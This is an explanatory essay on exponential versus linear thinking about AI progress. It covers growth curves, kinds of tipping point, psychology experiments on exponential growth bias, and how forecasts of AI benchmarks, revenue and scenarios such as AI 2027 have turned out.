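# Exponential and Linear Thinking about AI Progress, and Whether Capabilities Could Reach a Sudden Tipping Point

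## Linear growth, exponential growth and three kinds of tipping point

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage, so that it doubles at regular intervals. The two patterns can look alike for a long time and still end far apart. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), writers use this contrast to argue that most people underestimate future progress because they project past progress in a straight line, while the computing power behind AI, and some measures of what AI can do, have grown exponentially. Some also predict a tipping point after which machines quickly overtake human skills and those skills lose their value. Exponential growth alone is not enough to support that prediction, because computing power, measured capability, performance relative to people and the price of skilled work are separate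 quantities. One can grow smoothly while another changes suddenly or hardly at all.

Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, supplied the standard example of exponential growth in technology. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reported that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component was about 50 and doubling roughly every year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He later recalled that he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). The projection came true, and in 1975 Moore lowered the future rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the pattern from chips to technology as a whole. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil,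 2005) contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of history with a "historical exponential" one, and predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, brought the contrast to a mass audience in an essay on AI. Dashorst (2015), in a post also titled *The AI Revolution*, quoted Urban's claim that people find it natural to think linearly when they should think exponentially. Urban later told an audience at the Wharton business school that people instinctively resist the idea that the world is changing this fast, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

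### Four growth curves

Linear growth follows the formula y = y₀ + at, where y₀ is the starting value and a is the amount gained per period. Exponential growth follows y = y₀(1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the growth rate. The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is roughly 70 divided by its growth rate in percent, a rule of thumb given by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1989). A quantity growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years. At 1% a year it takes about seventy, so exponential growth can be slow.

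In practice the percentage growth rate often changes as the quantity gets bigger. A short equation covers the main possibilities:

dy/dt = (y/τ)(1 + Ky)

The left side is the speed of growth, τ sets the basic pace, and K sets how the percentage growth rate changes with size. When K is zero, growth is exponential. A negative K makes the percentage rate fall as y rises, which produces an S-curve (or logistic curve). This curve is nearly exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, halfway up, and then levels off at a ceiling of 1/|K|. A positive K makes the percentage rate rise with y, so growth is faster than exponential. All four curves in the table start at 1 and gain about 1 in the first period. K is −0.001 for the S-curve, which puts its ceiling at 1,000, and +0.001 for the faster-than-exponential curve.

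| Period | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 68.3 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 344 | 204 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 1,047 | 339 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value | 506 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | no finite value | 804 |
| 14 | 15 | 16,384 | no finite value | 943 |

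The fourth column has gaps because y becomes infinite just before period 10. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) solves the equation for positive K and finds that this happens τ ln(1 + 1/(Ky₀)) after the start. If the first doubling takes eight years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity. No real quantity reaches one, and the same paper notes that the formula fails near it because the derivation assumes that Ky is small, which stops being true as y grows.

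World population is the classic case of hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential and has a singularity. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population first grew exponentially, at a rate equivalent to doubling about every 2,000 years, and that hyperbolic growth began around 1700. He recounts that in 1960 von Foerster and colleagues put the singularity in 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions (2025)* puts it only slightly later, in 2030, but as its title states, this kind of growth has ended. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, note that the population growth rate peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the singularity in their own fit. A curve can therefore fit centuries of data and still be useless for predicting the next few decades.

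Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity. Kurzweil describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, and claims that the price-performance of computing has grown this way. The historian Michael Bess is sceptical of where such acceleration leads. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, he follows a series of ever shorter cycles to the fifteenth, about 27 years ahead, when a doubling takes roughly eight hours. He accepts that exponential patterns persist for a while in particular fields, such as Moore's law for chips, but objects to applying them uncritically to history as a whole. Part of the problem is that "a year of progress", unlike the number of components on a chip, has no unit anyone can check.

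### The pond

Meadows retells an old French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and, left alone, will cover its pond in 30 days. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond. That will be on the twenty-ninth day, because one more doubling will cover the whole pond.

The lily covers a quarter of the pond on day 28, about 3% on day 25 and less than 1% on day 23. An owner who looked on day 25 and projected the last day's gain in a straight line would expect the pond to be covered in another 62 days, but it takes only five. In Kurzweil's version, the owner leaves on holiday while the pads cover less than 1% of the lake, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it before he returns.

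People now apply this story to AI. Duke University's *The AI Bottle Applying the Arithmetic of Bartlett to Intelligence* (2026) uses bacteria in a bottle that looks 97% empty five minutes before it is full, and contrasts a "linear thinker", who finds the progress manageable, with an "exponential thinker", who does not. The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison depends on conditions that are known in the pond story. The pond has an edge, its owner can measure the covered share, and the doubling time stays fixed until the end. With AI, nobody knows where "full" lies or how many doublings remain, so the story cannot show that the world is at day 25 rather than day 10. Kurzweil himself warns of the opposite mistake, recognising an exponential and then expecting too much too soon, and cites share prices in the internet bubble of 1997–2000.

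### Logarithmic axes and the hidden bend

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than the equal amounts of an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, so it appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Linear growth flattens out, faster-than-exponential growth bends upward, and an S-curve runs straight for a while before levelling off. Readers who miss the axis labels can easily mistake a straight line on a logarithmic chart for linear growth.

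A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight on an ordinary chart, and Kurzweil uses this to explain why even experts extrapolate the current pace. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 7% a year reaches 122.5 after three years, while one that gains 7 a year reaches 121. After thirty years, the first reaches 761 and the second 310.

A harder problem is that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. In the table, the S-curve is 1.5% below the exponential at period 4 and 6% below at period 6, gaps that ordinary measurement error would hide. By period 8 it is 20% below, and its ceiling is little more than two doublings away. Yet on a logarithmic chart tall enough to show the whole exponential column, that 20% gap takes up about 2% of the height. An observer at period 8 could therefore justify fitting either curve.

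Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts the common retort that all exponentials eventually become S-curves (sigmoids), but argues that this doesn't settle when growth will slow. Predicting that requires understanding the process. For an epidemic, a forecaster has to know how fast the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it. A trend can also continue well past the limits of any one technology if new technologies add further S-curves, as airspeed records show. Each generation of engines improved until it reached its limits, and then a better type took over. This continued until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h and no one had sufficient reason to pay for a successor.

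For trends whose causes nobody understands, the post uses Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. Counted from 2019, AI's rapid improvement would last roughly seven more years. This estimate reflects ignorance about the trend more than it forecasts an end date, and it depends on the chosen start date. Counting from 2017 would add two years.

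### Measuring capability

To tell which curve AI progress follows, researchers need a way to measure capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, from the evaluation organisation METR, proposes the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. METR runs each model on many tasks. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.

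The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score, estimated from its results on benchmarks, or standard tests. Clark (2026) counts more than 40 of these benchmarks in *Import AI 458*. The score has no natural unit such as minutes, so a ten-point rise cannot be converted into a percentage gain in ability.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. On this scale, the step from 90% to 99%, which cuts failures tenfold, is more than six times as large as the step from 50% to 59%.

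### Three kinds of tipping point

An exponential curve has no tipping point. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but where the knee appears depends on how the chart is drawn. If the exponential column of the table is plotted up to period 10, the curve seems to take off around period 7. If it is plotted up to period 20, the take-off moves to about period 17, even though the value doubles every period in both charts. Anyone who claims that AI will reach a tipping point therefore has to identify something besides exponential growth.

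*Tipping Points* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) formally defines a tipping point as a discontinuity between the current and future states of a system. It distinguishes direct tips, in which gradual change in a variable leads to a jump in that same variable, from contextual tips, in which gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in another. Writers on AI use the term more loosely for any point after which change is much faster, and apply it to three different events.

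One kind of tipping point is a capability jump, in which training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rises steadily and at some level an absent ability appears at nearly full strength. This would be a contextual tip from compute to capability. Successive models would score near the bottom of the scale and the next would score far higher, with no scores in between even if developers had trained models of intermediate size. The gap would also have to appear under other measures, since a pass-or-fail score can hide gradual gains.

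In a threshold crossing, capability or cost continues its steady trend and passes a fixed mark, such as human performance or the cost of human work. Suppose a machine's cost per task halves every year, from $64 to $32, $16 and $8, while a person charges $10. A buyer who cares only about price hires people for the first three years and uses the machine in the fourth, even though the cost fell by the same proportion that year as in every other. The trend in cost or capability doesn't change at the crossing. The sudden change is in who wins, who gets hired or what the work pays. One example is skill obsolescence, in which a skill loses market value because AI or another technology supplies the same result more cheaply. This can happen to people who are as good at their work as ever.

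Feedback means that progress makes further progress faster. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, describes evolution and technology this way, with each stage's methods helping to create the next. In Urban's version, which Kottke (2015) summarises in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, an AI improves its own intelligence, which makes the next improvement easier to find, and so it advances in ever larger leaps. In the growth equation, this is a positive K. On a logarithmic chart, the line would curve upward because each doubling would take less time than the last. That curve alone would be weak evidence of feedback, because a surge of investment could also produce it. The case for feedback would also need signs that AI's own contribution to research was driving the acceleration.

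The three kinds of tipping point differ in how much warning they give. Anyone who knows a threshold and trusts the trend can estimate when it will be crossed. Feedback would give some notice, because doubling times would get shorter. A capability jump may leave no trace in the earlier data. One kind of tipping point can also set off another. If AI systems became better or cheaper than the people who develop them, crossing that threshold could start the feedback.

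## Why people extrapolate growth in a straight line

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it by intuition. The usual explanation is that people extend the curve as a straight line. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes Stango and Zinman's definition, which includes this explanation, as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". But a guess can be far too low without following a straight line, and the experiments provide much stronger evidence that people underestimate exponential growth than that they extrapolate it linearly.

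### Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment

Most of this research goes back to work that the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar published with Sagaria in 1975. They showed subjects a pollution index for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive estimate for 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would bring the index to about 22,000 in 1979. Nine out of ten subjects gave an estimate below half of that.

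Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a formula. If the true series is y = e^(bx), where x counts the years and b sets the growth rate, each year multiplies the index by e^b. People answer as if each year multiplied it by αe^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. For an unbiased person, both equal 1. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. They found that α was usually 1 or a little more.

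In the pollution example b is 1, so the index grows 2.72-fold a year, but someone with β = 0.2 and α = 1 would apply a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22. Starting from 148, their guesses for the next five years would be 181, 221, 270, 329 and 402. The last guess is less than 2% of the exponential value, 22,026, which they would expect the index to reach in 1999, 25 years after the last observation instead of five. When α is 1, the expected wait is 1/β times the actual wait, whatever the growth rate.

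A straight line would give similar numbers. Repeating the last year's gain of 93 leads to 613 in 1979, and the best-fitting line through all five points leads to about 283, so an answer near 400 could come from either a straight line or a slow exponential. Subjects who filled in the years one at a time provide better evidence. Wagenaar and Timmers report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that these subjects multiplied by the same factor at every step, which produces an exponential rather than a straight line. The two psychologists concluded that people use the right kind of rule but with too small a growth factor.

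The 1975 paper, which had at least 320 citations by January 2022, has a weakness in how it measures error. Its answer of 22,026 is right only if the series is exponential, and five rounded numbers cannot establish that. A fourth-degree polynomial (a sum of powers of x up to x⁴) also passes exactly through all five points. It reaches 4,353 in 1979, so a subject who extended it correctly would still count among the 90% who fell below half of the "correct" value. The size of the error therefore depends partly on the rule the experimenters assumed. There is better evidence that people guessed too low, because the formula implies that a typical subject answered a few hundred, which is far too low for the polynomial as well. Later experimenters removed the ambiguity by stating the growth rate, and most people still guessed too low.

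### Falling series and extra observations

Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that the bias would shrink if people saw the same process as a decline. The pollution series in reverse runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and reaches 3 after five more years. A fall from 403 to 3 is much easier to believe than a climb from 148 to 22,026, although the arithmetic is the same. Many growing quantities have a falling counterpart. For example, land per person falls as population grows, and the amount of petrol a dollar buys falls as prices rise.

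Timmers and Wagenaar tested the idea on 35 students in Utrecht, who saw 21 falling series for the years 1971 to 1975 and had 30 seconds for each. Some predicted the value for 1980, assuming that nothing would stop the trend. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the starting numbers. The best quarter of the students gave predictions that the two researchers count as correct, while the weakest quarter did hardly better than people usually do with rising series.

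For a series that starts at 25,000 and falls with b = −0.5, the correct value for 1980 is 278. The fitted formula gives a median student's answer of about 440, which is 1.6 times too high. For a series rising at the same rate, it gives an answer more than seven times too low for a person with β = 0.2 and α = 1. The error is smaller for falling series partly because they can't fall below zero, so the possible answers cover a much smaller range.

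The remaining students estimated when each series would reach a stated level. The correct year was always 1980, and even the weaker students answered 1980 or 1982. People may therefore have better intuitions when asked for a date than when asked for a quantity, but the experiment shows this only for falling series.

These results are hard to reconcile with straight-line thinking. The last drop in the reversed pollution series is 694, so a linear thinker who repeated it would predict too steep a fall, to below zero the next year. The students' predictions fell too slowly.

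Timmers and Wagenaar got a different result with graphs. They showed 27 students 72 graphs, each with one curve that accelerated towards the edge of the chart and another that started steeply and then slowed. Both curves in every graph would cross the edge at the same point, but in 67% of the judgements the students expected the slowing curve to get there sooner. Someone who extended the visible part of each curve with a ruler would make the same mistake. The students strongly favoured the slowing curve when the curves bent sharply, but showed no preference when they bent most gently.

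To reconcile the two results, Timmers and Wagenaar proposed that people estimate a growth factor from the differences between neighbouring values. The early differences are large in a falling series, which suggests fast change, but small in a rising one, which suggests slow change. Most of a rising series' growth comes after the part people have seen.

If that is right, extra observations should make predictions worse, because they cut the same rise into smaller steps. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this on 128 psychology students in Leiden. Some saw the rise from 3 to 148 as three values (3, 20, 148), others as five, and others as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). An exponential through these points would reach about 8,100 at the position the students were asked to predict. The lines fitted to their answers give roughly 780 for three values, 440 for five and 320 for seven. The students were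 almost insensitive to the growth rate in all three conditions, but those who saw fewer values were more willing to give a large number. Wagenaar and Timmers had seen the same effect in earlier experiments that showed growth without numbers, including a set on duckweed spreading over a pond.

Nobody has run this experiment with AI progress, but if the effect carries over, someone who follows a technology through frequent small updates could have a weaker sense of its growth than someone who looks every few years.

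### Competing explanations

Researchers disagreed early on about how people extrapolate growth. Jones (1984) argued in *Perception of inflation* that people use a polynomial rather than an exponential. The Leiden experiment counts against the simplest version of this theory. A polynomial through more points rises faster, so the students' predictions should have increased from 737 with three values to 2,625 with five and 4,035 with seven. Instead, their predictions fell as they saw more values, and only the three-value group matched the polynomial prediction. Keren, whose data Jones had reanalysed, replied that the underestimation is well documented but the computation behind it is "less clear", which still seems a fair description.

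Another possibility is partial linearisation, in which people's expectations lie between a straight line and the true curve. This can be checked against a Swiss online experiment run on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. In the experiment, 227 university students from outside mathematics, science and engineering read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. When the students learned that cases were growing by 9% a day, their median answer was 5,000, against a true value of about 13,000. At 26% a day, it was 15,000, against a true value of about a million.

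Adding 9% of the original 974 cases every day, as with simple interest, gives about 3,600 cases. Adding 26% gives about 8,600. Both median answers are somewhat above these linear results, but at the faster rate the median is far below the exponential result. Economists have modelled such beliefs as a weighted average of the linear and exponential results. To reproduce the median answers, the exponential needs a weight of about 15% at the slow rate and less than 1% at the fast one. Wagenaar's formula also needs a different value for each rate. With α set to 1, β is 0.63 for slow growth and 0.39 for fast growth. Both models can summarise the answers to a given problem, but neither has a constant that works across problems.

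People may extrapolate growth in a straight line partly because the correct arithmetic is too hard. Few people can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in their heads, but adding the same amount 30 times is easy. They may do the addition and then adjust the result upwards by too little. This would explain why their error grows so quickly with the growth rate, because the gap between the result of the addition and the correct answer grows too.

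People may also lower their predictions on purpose. Trend damping, which means predicting that a trend will continue but weaken, is often sensible because populations run out of space and epidemics run out of people to infect. Very few things grow 2.7-fold a year for a decade, so experience gives a subject reason to doubt a pollution index of 22,026.

A damped guess can be the most likely outcome and still be a poor basis for planning. Suppose the pollution index has a 60% chance of stopping at 148 and a 40% chance of growing to 22,026. The most likely value is 148, but the probability-weighted average is about 8,900, and anyone preparing for the consequences needs to consider that larger number.

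Damping cannot account for the whole bias, however. The experimenters told their subjects to assume that nothing would interfere with the process, although some may have ignored this. Stronger evidence is that people also misjudge growth that has already happened, which an expectation that it will soon level off cannot explain. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports an experiment in which participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average estimates formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

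### What reduces the bias

As a remedy, half of the students in the Swiss experiment learned the disease's doubling time, while the other half learned its daily growth rate. The doubling time was eight days for the slower epidemic and three days for the faster one. Both groups also estimated how many cases the country would avoid within 30 days by slowing the faster epidemic to the pace of the slower one.

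| Question | True answer (approx.) | Median answer, growth rate given | Median answer, doubling time given | Share too low, growth rate given | Share too low, doubling time given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, slower epidemic | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Cases, faster epidemic | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

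Doubling times help because people can count doublings instead of calculating a power. Thirty days contain ten doublings of three days each, which multiply a quantity by about 1,000. The median answer of 256,000 corresponds to about eight doublings, so the students still fell short, but by a factor of four instead of 67. For the slower epidemic, 30 days contain slightly fewer than four doublings. Many students may have rounded up to four, which gives about 15,600 cases, close to the median answer.

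The question about slowing the epidemic was the hardest in both forms. Its answer is the difference between the answers to the other two questions, but only 23% of the students in the growth-rate group and 15% in the doubling-time group gave the difference between their own two estimates. Most of the others gave a smaller number. So people who underestimate growth underestimate the benefit of slowing it even more.

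Logarithmic axes have more mixed results. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each made predictions from 20 charts of an epidemic. They underestimated most on ordinary axes and when the epidemic was further advanced. On logarithmic axes, at least some predictions came close to the target. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people described graphs badly on logarithmic axes because they misread the small marks between the labelled values as evenly spaced. On ordinary axes, around 90% of answers to questions about what the graph showed were correct. Logarithmic axes were more useful for judging future growth, where around 40% of people with ordinary axes chose the wrong answer. But when another question required participants to estimate growth, they guessed too low on ordinary axes and too high on logarithmic ones.

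The bias is hard to remove, even with methods that should help. In Wagenaar's experiments, β did not change when subjects worked forward one year at a time, presumably because they repeated the same wrong factor at each step. Practice led subjects to give larger numbers but did not make them much more sensitive to the growth rate. Even an advanced mathematical education does not remove the bias, according to research reviewed in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

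Knowing about the bias is not enough to avoid it either. At the end of the Swiss experiment, the students saw the question about the faster epidemic again and estimated how the others had answered it. In the growth-rate group, 83% believed that most of the others had guessed too low, and they were right, since 90% had. In the doubling-time group the share was 91%. Most of these students had made the same error a few minutes earlier. They may have considered themselves exceptions, which would fit the finding that many non-experts overestimate how well they can judge exponential growth. Or they may have suspected their own answers were wrong but been unable to improve them without a calculator.

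### Testing the bias on AI

None of these experiments involves AI, but Nathan Meikle (2018) argues in his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, that two biases make people underestimate AI. The first, exponential growth bias, keeps them unaware of how fast it is improving. The second, motivated reasoning, is the habit of reaching conclusions one would like to be true, and it makes them unwilling to accept the consequences of fast progress, such as mass unemployment.

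Meikle's example of a successful exponential forecast is the human genome. In 1990, scientists set out to sequence it within 15 years, although they had completed only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace the work would have taken thousands of years, but they counted on computers getting faster and finished in 13. Meikle applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver. Someone thinking linearly would say the car has a long way to go, while someone thinking exponentially would say its capability only has to triple.

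The genome is like the lily pond because scientists can count its letters and know the total. But it is unclear what "34% as capable" would mean for a driver, and the last part of the job might be rare, dangerous situations that are harder than everything before them.

Meikle planned six studies. Three were to test whether people underestimate what AI can already do, whether they underestimate how quickly it will progress, and whether the bias gets worse with faster growth and longer horizons. The other three were on motivated reasoning, and were to test whether people accept the arguments for rapid progress but reject the implications, whether they reject only the unpleasant implications, and whether the two biases interact.

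*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a short journal article by Meikle and Bonner, followed six years later. A University of Kansas press release from April 2024, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, describes two experiments with several hundred participants in the United States. It reports that people tended to underestimate AI capabilities because of exponential growth bias, and that they rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. In one question, participants imagined that AI had become as intelligent as humans 20 years from now and rated how positive they felt about that future.

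The finding on motivated reasoning covers a problem that the pollution and epidemic experiments do not. If people supply a growth rate and then reject its consequences, better arithmetic will not change their minds. But they may have reasons other than wishful thinking. A person can believe that AI will improve quickly and still doubt that it will cause mass unemployment, because employers may be slow to adopt it or new jobs may appear. Meikle cites a Gallup poll in which most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, though not their own. Most of them will be right if AI eliminates only a minority of jobs, so their answers need not be self-deception.

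Motivated reasoning can also push forecasts up. People who have invested in AI, work on it or hope it will cure diseases have a motive to expect rapid progress. We can't tell from a sample of the general public which of these motives influences published forecasts more.

The evidence on growth bias is harder to apply to AI. In the epidemic experiment, the question included the growth rate, so the correct answer could be calculated. To show that people underestimate AI for the same reason, a researcher needs a correct value for AI's capabilities to compare with their estimates. One exists for present capabilities, at least on well-defined tasks, because a computer either has done the task or has not. But someone who doesn't know that a program has beaten professional poker players may have missed the news rather than misjudged a growth curve. Future capabilities have no correct value yet.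 A researcher can get one only by assuming a growth rate, and the experiment then tests whether people can work out what that rate implies, not whether AI will grow that way.

In the press release, Meikle says that AI has progressed exponentially "in tandem with computing speed". Computing speed did grow exponentially, but if AI's capabilities grow more slowly, a straight-line forecast of them could be more accurate than one that assumes regular doubling.

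The press release also illustrates how difficult these numbers are. To show that intuition fails, Meikle asks whether one would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and says the penny would be worth "more than 184 billion dollars". It would actually be worth about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

Subjects in the Dutch experiments had 20 or 30 seconds for each problem, and subjects in the Swiss one had no calculator. Professional forecasters can fit a trend, plot it on a logarithmic axis and let a computer do the multiplication. If their forecasts are wrong, it is more likely because they chose the wrong trend than because they could not extend it. The bias is a better guide to how AI is judged by people who do no calculation, such as a manager deciding whether to retrain staff or a student choosing a profession. If their β is near 0.2 and the quantity they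 care about is growing exponentially, they will expect to have several times as long to prepare as they actually have.

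## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have underestimated most of the AI test scores they were asked about and, by a wide margin, the revenue of AI companies. Exponential growth bias would make most forecasts too low. But some of the same people made forecasts that were too high on other questions in the same year, and the reasons they gave rarely involved linear growth.

### Forecasts that were too low

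The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores a tournament the institute held in 2022 for 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Three of the benchmarks test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

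These four results are hardly independent tests, since better language models contributed to most or all of them. The participants were far too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate every new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend, although FRI notes that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

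*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys every month. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

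That apparent five years of progress in a few weeks rests on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader points out in a comment under the post. A score of 14% is about two problems, and 33% is five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a higher figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. The experts' forecasts were too low on either figure, but so few problems can't show by how many years.

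In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so part of the panel's error was about what AI could already do.

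Early results like these make forecasts look too low more often than they are. If a model passes an end-of-2026 forecast in May, we know immediately that the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until the year is over. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed give a fairer test.

### Errors in both directions

In one such test, the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast developments in AI during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group tended to expect fast progress. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes.

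| Measure | Start | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
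| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Log-odds make the benchmark errors easier to compare. On that scale, the median forecasts implied a gain of about 1.1 on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The actual gains were 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 2.1 on Cybench. On average, progress was only about a fifth faster than the forecasters expected, but they did not predict which benchmark would improve more.

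The forecasters' written reasons help explain this. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast scores close to 90%, where they expected the benchmark to level off. Such a score would have been remarkable, since all the models Epoch has run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems. On Cybench, some forecasters said the tasks were hard and did not extend the trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would draw scrutiny. Their forecast was too low because they misjudged what companies would publish, an error unrelated to growth curves.

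AI company leaders have tended to forecast faster progress than occurred, though Todd thinks only slightly faster. He estimates that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18. Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 will be a harder test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that events will have clearly falsified it by the middle of that year.

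Surveys that ask for dates are harder to score, because the answers depend so much on the wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The date with a 50% chance was 2061 in their 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Yet of 18 specific tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. In 2023, researchers who gave a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116 instead of 2047. Because these differences are so large, a revision of a few years is weak evidence about anyone's view of growth. Revisions also go in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with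 AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, moved later during 2025 and then sharply earlier.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI systems could soon take over AI research and then advance rapidly. It presents the course of events its authors thought most likely. Todd points out that such a scenario tends to run earlier than a median forecast, because most of the things that can disrupt a schedule cause delays.

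The scenario had AI agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of that year was still only 80.9%. It underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures. Todd estimates that, across the milestones as a whole, actual progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 80%, events that take a year in the scenario would take 15 months in reality, which is an impressive record for a forecast that many readers considered extreme.

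The scenario's grade for AI's contribution to its own development changed in November 2026, after METR examined progress inside Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the AI Futures Project's response that if METR's estimates are right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, so this part of the grade could change again. Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, had earlier moved his estimate away from it. Mainly because of METR's report, he then moved his median date for an AI that can do all of AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

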